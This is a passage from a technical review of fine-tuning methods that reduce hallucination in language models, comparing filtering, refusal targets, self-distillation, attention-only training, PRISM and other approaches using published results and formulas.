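By this measure, Gemma 3 4B, a Google model about the size of Qwen3-4B, encoded 42.9% of the facts but could directly recall only 10.5%, so about three-quarters of the facts it had encoded failed the stricter test. In the much larger Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 98.1% and 72.4%. The gap was widest for obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-read pages but could directly recall only 63.3%. For the most-read pages, the figures were 99.5% and 84.6%.

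Recall Rewrite's test is less demanding, since two questions out of five are enough to pass, but it also measures what the model can recall rather than what it has stored. Some of the 8,199 claims it removed were probably stored in the model. As models get larger, a label of "unknown" may more often mark a fact that the model has stored but can't easily recall.

It is unclear whether removing such claims helps. If hallucinations come from interference between new facts and old ones, as Kaplan and colleagues argue, training on a fact the model already stores should change its weights less and do less harm. It might even make the fact easier to recall. But Ghosal and colleagues found that training on poorly stored facts made a model worse at answering other questions, which favours removal. An experiment could settle this by training one model on facts that are encoded but not recalled and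 another on facts that are not encoded at all.

UNIT-cut's score is closer to a test of encoding, because the base model scores each token of the claim with the preceding part of the response in context. A developer could run both tests on the same data to find claims that pass UNIT-cut but fail Recall Rewrite. Those claims may be facts the model stores but can't recall, or they may just be easy to guess from the context.

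The figures from Calderon and colleagues don't apply directly to instruction data. The facts all come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in pre-training, while many other sources are less well covered. A fact also counts as known only if the model passes all four questions, which makes the gap look large.

### Dependence on a teacher model, and cost

Both methods rely on a stronger model, whose tendencies can enter the data. In Recall Rewrite, GPT-5 mini determines what counts as a claim, how hard the questions are, which answers pass and how the edited response is worded. In one case, a claim about a Rust language feature failed the test, and GPT-5 mini rewrote working code to avoid the feature when it should only have deleted a statement. Such damage was uncommon, and the median edited response kept 97% of its characters. Evidence Rewrite used an older model, GPT-4o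 mini, so part of the difference between the two methods may come from the models they used.

The calls to GPT-5 mini cost $43.98 for 3,468 examples, or about 1.3 cents each. At that rate, Alpaca's 52,002 examples would cost about $660 and a million examples about $12,700, if the responses were of similar length. These figures exclude the cost of running the base model, which generates ten answers for each of 39,853 claims. That is almost 400,000 answers, or about 115 per training example, compared with ten per example for NOVA.

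Writing the questions accounts for $27.64 of the total. A developer who moves to another base model can reuse the claims and questions, and would pay again only to judge the new answers and edit the responses, which cost about $14.

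## Keeping unfamiliar examples while changing the target or the training

NOVA and Recall Rewrite remove material from the training data. This can remove useful lessons in writing along with the unfamiliar facts, and it doesn't help a developer who wants the model to learn new facts. Some researchers therefore keep the unfamiliar examples but change their target responses, so that the model isn't trained to state facts it doesn't know. Others leave the data unchanged and change how training updates the model.

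### Drawing the target from the model itself

FLAME, which Sheng-Chieh Lin and colleagues published in 2024, replaces the whole target with an answer sampled from the base model when an instruction asks for facts. Training should therefore introduce few facts that the model couldn't already produce. But the base model's answer may be false, and training then reinforces the mistake. In Becker and colleagues' comparison, FLAME scored slightly lower on biographies than ordinary tuning.

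Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *NILE*, start from the original target and revise it with knowledge drawn from the base model:

1. Show the base model two similar instructions, each with a list of relevant knowledge that GPT-4 wrote, and have it write such a list for the training instruction.
2. Give GPT-4 the instruction, the original target and the base model's list, and ask for a better response.
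3. Score the revised response, and go back to the original target if the score is too low.

The score compares how easily the base model produces the revised response $a$ with and without the list $k$:

$$\text{ICI}(q, a) = \frac{\ell(a \mid q, k)}{\ell(a \mid q)}$$

Here $q$ is the instruction and $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the tokens in $a$. Hu and colleagues treat a high ratio as a sign that the list helps. But log-probabilities are negative, so in the printed formula a lower ratio means the list helps more. If the list raises the average from −1.0 to −0.5, the ratio is 0.5, compared with 1 if the list makes no difference. If step 3 used the formula as printed, it would reject the responses that the list helps most. The harm would be small, because the thresholds reject only 1% of the revised responses for Alpaca and 2% for OpenOrca, the other dataset in the study.

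With LLaMA-3.1-8B and Alpaca-GPT4, NILE raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of helpfulness judged by a GPT-4 model, from 7.6% to 10.7%. When GPT-4 revised the targets without the base model's list, the win rate was 9.1%, so about half of the gain came from GPT-4's rewriting alone. Swapping in another model's lists gave better evidence that the source of the knowledge matters. When GPT-4 revised Llama's training data with lists from a Mistral model, the win rate was 9.1%, compared with 10.8% when the lists came from Llama by the same simplified procedure. When the training data was OpenOrca, the swap cut the score on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, from 64 to 22. Mismatched facts are unlikely to explain so large a fall, and the model may have stopped giving answers in the format the test requires.

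These benchmarks measure helpfulness and reasoning, so NILE's effect on hallucination is unclear. The procedure also doesn't check the base model's list against a reliable source. If the list gives a wrong birth year for Marta Hollenbeck, the error can end up in the revised target unless GPT-4 removes it.

### Testing the model and treating the failures differently

Wan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Verification to Nip Hallucination in the Bud*, compared discarding unfamiliar examples with two ways of keeping them. Their method, Knowledge Consistent Alignment, gives the base model a short exam on each of 70,000 instructions:

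1. GPT-3.5 decides whether answering the instruction requires outside knowledge and, if so, writes a passage that supplies it.
2. GPT-3.5 turns the passage into three multiple-choice questions with four options each.
3. The base model answers each question with the option it considers most probable.
4. If the model misses any of the three questions, the example counts as unfamiliar.

A model that guesses passes the exam once in 64 attempts, and one that gets each question right 80% of the time still fails about half of its exams. But the questions come from GPT-3.5's passage, not from the target response, so a target with obscure details could still pass if the passage covers only the basics. Recognising an answer among four options is also easier than producing it.

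In the first treatment, open-book tuning, Wan and colleagues added the passage to the instruction so the model could take the facts from the prompt. In the second, they replaced the target with a sentence saying that the model doesn't know the necessary facts. In the third, they discarded the example. GPT-4 then judged whether each of the tuned model's answers conflicted with known facts and rated its helpfulness from 1 to 10. The table shows the results averaged over four benchmarks.

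| Treatment of unfamiliar examples | Llama-2 13B, hallucination rate (%) | Llama-2 13B, helpfulness | Pythia 7B, hallucination rate (%) | Pythia 7B, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left unchanged | 35.4 | 8.2 | 65.7 | 5.6 |
| Passage added to the instruction | 32.8 | 8.4 | 68.1 | 5.6 |
| Discarded | 33.7 | 8.3 | 62.0 | 5.7 |
| Target replaced by a refusal | 30.1 | 6.9 | 54.4 | 2.9 |

The study also covered Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B. Discarding unfamiliar examples lowered the hallucination rate in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 1.6 to 4.4 points, depending on the model. Open-book tuning lowered it in 13 of the 16, and all three exceptions were on Pythia. About 30% of the training examples were unfamiliar to Pythia, so it was trained on many instructions with a passage attached and then tested on questions without one. On the other three models, open-book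 tuning worked about as well as discarding the examples, and neither noticeably reduced helpfulness.

These are modest gains on small benchmarks, one of which has only 80 prompts. Wan and colleagues also did not discard an equal number of random examples for comparison, so some of the benefit of discarding may come from training on less data.

Refusal targets look best in the table, but the hallucination rates exclude the prompts that the model refused. On one benchmark, the Llama-2 13B model trained on refusal targets refused 30% of the prompts and hallucinated on 37.6% of the rest, while the standard model answered every prompt and hallucinated on 38.1%. Averaged over the benchmarks, the standard models hallucinated more often on the refused prompts than on the others, so excluding those prompts should have lowered the rate even if the remaining answers were no better. The refusal targets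 therefore probably did not improve the answers that the 13B model gave on that one benchmark.

### Teaching the model to say it doesn't know

Replacing the answers to unfamiliar training questions with refusals can teach the model to decline such questions, as Kang and colleagues' experiments showed, whereas discarding the questions does not. In a preliminary test, Gekhman and colleagues changed the answers to Unknown training questions to "I don't know". Long training then no longer lowered accuracy on the questions the model answered.

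The drawback is that the model may refuse too much. Wan and colleagues found that Pythia refused 95% of TruthfulQA prompts, while Mistral refused 19%. Pythia's rate may be accurate for a weak model, but it leaves the user with almost no answers, and Pythia's helpfulness rating on that benchmark fell from 4.5 to 1.1. Wan and colleagues also describe an alternative from earlier work on question answering, which keeps the correct answer and adds a sentence about how certain the model is. This preserves the information in the target but still trains the model to state an unfamiliar fact.

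Meta used refusals as training targets for Llama 3, according to its 2024 report on the models. It took passages from the pre-training data and had Llama 3 write a factual question about each one. Llama 3 then answered each question several times and judged its answers against the passage. If the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal to that question.

This procedure, which Meta called knowledge probing, creates new examples without editing the existing instruction data. It also uses facts from the pre-training data, so some of the refusals may cover facts that the model stores but can't recall. Human-written targets would still need a filter to catch facts that were never in the pre-training data, unless the refusals generalise to those facts too.

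### Training only the attention layers

A developer can also leave every target unchanged and restrict which weights the training updates. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Kaplan and colleagues tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on equal numbers of known and unknown facts while freezing one part or the other. The table gives accuracy at the end of training, including for a run with self-distillation, their other method.

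| Training | New facts learned (%) | Held-out known facts correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1 | 78.2 |
| Attention only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| All weights, with self-distillation | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| All weights, known facts only | – | 95.8 |

Training only the attention weights had nearly the same effect as deleting the unknown facts, but didn't require identifying them. The model learned the question format and answered 94.6% of the known training examples correctly, but it learned almost none of the new facts.

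Kaplan and colleagues also trained smaller groups of weights and found that held-out accuracy fell mainly as the model learned more new facts, so the attention weights may not be special. When they trained one group within the feed-forward part, the model learned 8.6% of the new facts and held-out accuracy stayed at 91.8%. With a larger group, it learned 24.2% and accuracy stayed at 88.3%. A passage in the appendix says that training all the attention weights is too permissive and that only a single group of them is safe to train. The published scores contradict this, since training all the attention weights worked slightly better than training any single group.

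These results also cast some doubt on Ghosal and colleagues' theory that unfamiliar facts do harm by shifting attention away from the subject of a question. If that were the main cause here, training only the attention weights should have left most of the harm. However, their theory concerns a one-layer model, and frozen feed-forward weights may limit how far a deep model's attention can usefully shift.

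### Self-distillation

Freezing weights is no help if the developer wants the model to learn the new facts. Self-distillation allows this by penalising changes in the model's predictions. Kaplan and colleagues train the model for one epoch, save a frozen copy as the "teacher", and continue training the "student" with a combined loss:

$$L = L_{\text{target}} + \lambda D$$

The first term is the usual loss on the target tokens. The second, with a weight of $\lambda$, measures how far the student's predictions have moved from the teacher's. For a training text with $n$ tokens, it is

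$$D = \frac{\tau^2}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \sum_{v} P_j(v) \log \frac{P_j(v)}{Q_j(v)}$$

Here $P_j(v)$ and $Q_j(v)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to token $v$ at position $j$. Both depend on a temperature $\tau$, which exaggerates the differences between likely and unlikely tokens when below 1. The inner sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions match and grows when the student assigns a low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. In the main experiments, $\lambda$ is 1 and $\tau$ is 0.5.

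Suppose the training data place the invented city of Bergadena in Greece, but the teacher gives Italy a probability of 0.9 and Greece 0.1. The ordinary loss pushes the probability of Greece towards 1. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\tau = 1$, the combined loss for this example alone is lowest at the average of the target and the teacher's prediction, which is 0.55 for Greece and 0.45 for Italy. With $\tau = 0.5$, it is lowest when Greece has a probability of about 0.63. Greece becomes the model's most probable answer, while its other predictions change less. The model would also be less confident in the new fact, which a test of only its most probable answer would not reveal.

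The penalty raised held-out accuracy to 90.8%, compared with 78.0% under standard tuning, but reduced the share of new facts learned by 1.2 points. In the two larger models, held-out accuracy stayed at about 95%, only two to three points below the runs without unknown facts. Accuracy improved most on less firmly known facts. In the smallest model, accuracy on MaybeKnown questions ended at about 58% with self-distillation and 43% without it.

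Kaplan and colleagues also tried penalising changes to the weights directly, but none of these methods raised held-out accuracy above 83% unless the penalty was so strong that the model learned fewer than half of the new facts. They then applied the distillation penalty to only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position, which worked almost as well as using the whole vocabulary. Applying it to 76 random tokens had no effect. The benefit seems to come from preserving the model's ranking of plausible answers, which fits their view that the damage comes from interference between similar facts.

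Using a copy of the untuned base model as the teacher slowed learning and gave the lowest held-out accuracy, possibly because the copy had not yet learned the task format. Copies from after the first epoch had already started to forget. In these experiments, the first epoch used only known facts, so the developer still needed to identify some familiar examples.

### The test on Alpaca

Kaplan and colleagues ran both methods on ordinary instruction data, using the same Alpaca examples as their standard tuning run, without familiarity labels or a special first epoch. They measured instruction-following with AlpacaEval, in which a larger Llama model compared each tuned model's answers with reference answers.

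| Training | Held-out facts correct after epoch 5 (%) | Points below the highest score in any run | AlpacaEval after epoch 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.5 | 7.4 | 50.5 |
| Self-distillation | 85.2 | 1.7 | 52.3 |
| Attention only | 86.0 | 0.9 | 47.2 |

Standard tuning reached the highest factual score, 86.9%, after its third epoch, while the other two runs scored best at the end of training. A developer who stopped standard tuning after three epochs would have had a model at least as accurate on these facts as those from the other two methods. The advantage of those methods is that the developer doesn't have to work out when to stop.

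On the 229 test facts, standard tuning and self-distillation differ by 13 questions, and the two new methods differ by only two. AlpacaEval, which used 200 instructions, is even less precise. The untuned model scored from 37.8% to 39.8% across three runs of the same test, and a score near 50% on 200 instructions has a standard error of about 3.5 points. These results are too imprecise to rank the three methods on instruction-following, but they do show that all three improved on the base model.

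### Lowering confidence in doubtful facts

PRISM, by Xu and colleagues, changes the training only at tokens that state facts. It breaks each target into atomic claims, marks where they occur in the text, and gives every sentence a risk score from 0 (well supported) to 1 (unsupported). A sentence also inherits the risk of any earlier sentence that it depends on. At the marked positions, PRISM adds a loss that discourages confidence in the target token:

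$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{N_{\text{fact}}} \sum_t \alpha_t \left(-\log(1 - p_t)\right)$$

Here $p_t$ is the model's probability for the target token, $N_{\text{fact}}$ is the number of tokens in factual spans, and $\alpha_t$ is the risk score if the penalty applies and 0 otherwise. The penalty applies only if the target token is the model's first choice and would remain so after PRISM multiplied its probability by one minus the risk score and shared the remainder among the other tokens.

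In "Hollenbeck was born in 1841", the model might give the target year, 1841, a probability of 0.5 and its next choice, 1850, a probability of 0.1. With a risk of 0.4, the probability of 1841 would drop to 0.3 and that of 1850 would rise to 0.14. PRISM would apply the penalty because 1841 would still come first. With a risk of 0.9, the probabilities would be 0.05 and 0.19, so 1850 would come first and PRISM would not apply the penalty. With a risk of 1, the target's probability would drop to zero, so the penalty can never apply. The rule therefore exempts the least supported facts, the ones a developer would most want to discourage.

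The full method may handle those facts differently. In testing its parts, Xu and colleagues describe a "knowledge mask" that removes doubtful factual spans from the ordinary loss, but their main formula applies that loss to every token. On Qwen3-4B, the factual average was 74.0 with standard tuning, 73.8 with the mask but not the penalty, and 74.5 with the full method.

On the factual tests, which supply documents in the prompt, PRISM's average was higher than NOVA's by 0.1 points on Qwen3-4B, 0.8 on Qwen3-8B and 5.8 on Llama-3.1-8B. On four general benchmarks, PRISM's average was 3.0 points higher than NOVA's on Qwen3-4B, equal on Qwen3-8B and 1.2 points lower on Llama-3.1-8B. Xu and colleagues also tested selective abstention learning (SEAL), which adds a "reject" token to the vocabulary. The model can assign probability to this token when a target doesn't match its knowledge. SEAL scored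 below PRISM on the factual tests for every model.

PRISM's settings may matter more than the method itself. On Qwen3-4B, the IFEval score was 53.4 with $\lambda = 0.01$, 63.4 with 0.1 and 51.8 with 0.5. These differences suggest that much of PRISM's advantage on general benchmarks, where it used $\lambda = 0.1$, could be due to chance.

### Adding less familiar facts in stages

Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, change the order of the training data. They sort about 169,000 quiz questions into SliCK's four categories and tune the model on the MaybeKnown ones until its test accuracy peaks. Then they sort all the questions again. Those that have moved from WeaklyKnown or Unknown to MaybeKnown join the training data for a second stage. To limit forgetting, they also include a fifth of the questions that the model now knows well in each epoch of this stage.

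The first stage changed the category of many questions the model had never trained on. In LLaMA-3-8B, 43% of the WeaklyKnown questions and 8% of the Unknown ones became MaybeKnown or HighlyKnown, compared with 31% and 3% in Qwen2-7B. However, 14% of LLaMA's HighlyKnown questions and 21% of Qwen's dropped to a lower category. Some of these changes are due to chance, because the categories depend on random prompts and sampling. But Li and colleagues tested the untuned model twice and concluded that much of the change came from training.

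They suggest that the model inferred new facts from related ones. It may instead have become better at recalling facts it had already stored, which would cause the same shift between categories. For the complete method, they report a 24% increase in the knowledge the model acquired.

Gradual Learning still leaves out most unfamiliar facts. Of the 71,855 questions that were Unknown to Qwen2-7B, only 1,932 had become MaybeKnown by the start of the second stage. The method also needs single questions with short answers, so a developer could not apply it to biographies or essays without a different test of familiarity.

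### How the alternatives compare with filtering

| Approach | Can the model learn new facts? | Instruction-following | Main extra cost | Familiarity estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering with NOVA | Mostly not | Similar or better on Alpaca, mixed elsewhere | Ten sampled answers per example | Required |
| Refusal targets | No | Less helpful | An exam or repeated sampling | Required |
| Open-book tuning | Not tested | Similar | GPT-3.5 writes passages and exams | Required |
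| NILE | Not tested | Better | GPT-4 revises every target | Optional, for the final check |
| Attention only | Almost none | Similar or slightly lower | None | Not required |
| Self-distillation | Yes | Similar | A second copy of the model | Not required on Alpaca |
| PRISM | Yes, but with lower confidence in some | Mixed | Claim extraction and risk scores | Not required |
| Gradual Learning | Some | Not tested | Repeated testing and a second stage | Required twice |

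The methods differ a lot in how much money and compute they need. GPT-4's revisions in NILE cost about 1.3 cents per example for LLaMA-3.1-8B on Alpaca, or roughly $680 for the whole dataset, which is close to the estimate for Recall Rewrite. Li and colleagues' first sorting takes 170 answers per question, about 29 million in total. Self-distillation needs no sampled answers or outside model, but the teacher has to process every training batch alongside the student. Training only the attention weights can even take less compute than standard tuning, because there are fewer weights to update.

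Only some of these approaches have been compared directly with filtering. Wan and colleagues compared discarding unfamiliar examples with refusals and open-book tuning, and Xu and colleagues compared NOVA with PRISM and SEAL. Kaplan and colleagues compared their methods with a model trained only on known facts, which is what a perfect filter would produce on a quiz. They did not compare them with NOVA or Recall Rewrite on instruction data. A fair test would tune the same base model on Alpaca with each method, for the same number of updates, and include a random selection of the same size as NOVA's.

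Such a test would need to measure more than forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues score only facts that the model knew before tuning, and self-distillation leaves every confident target in place. Self-distillation could therefore protect what the model knows about Milan and still let the model invent a birth year for Hollenbeck. A FActScore test on obscure people, reported with and without refusals, would show whether this happens.
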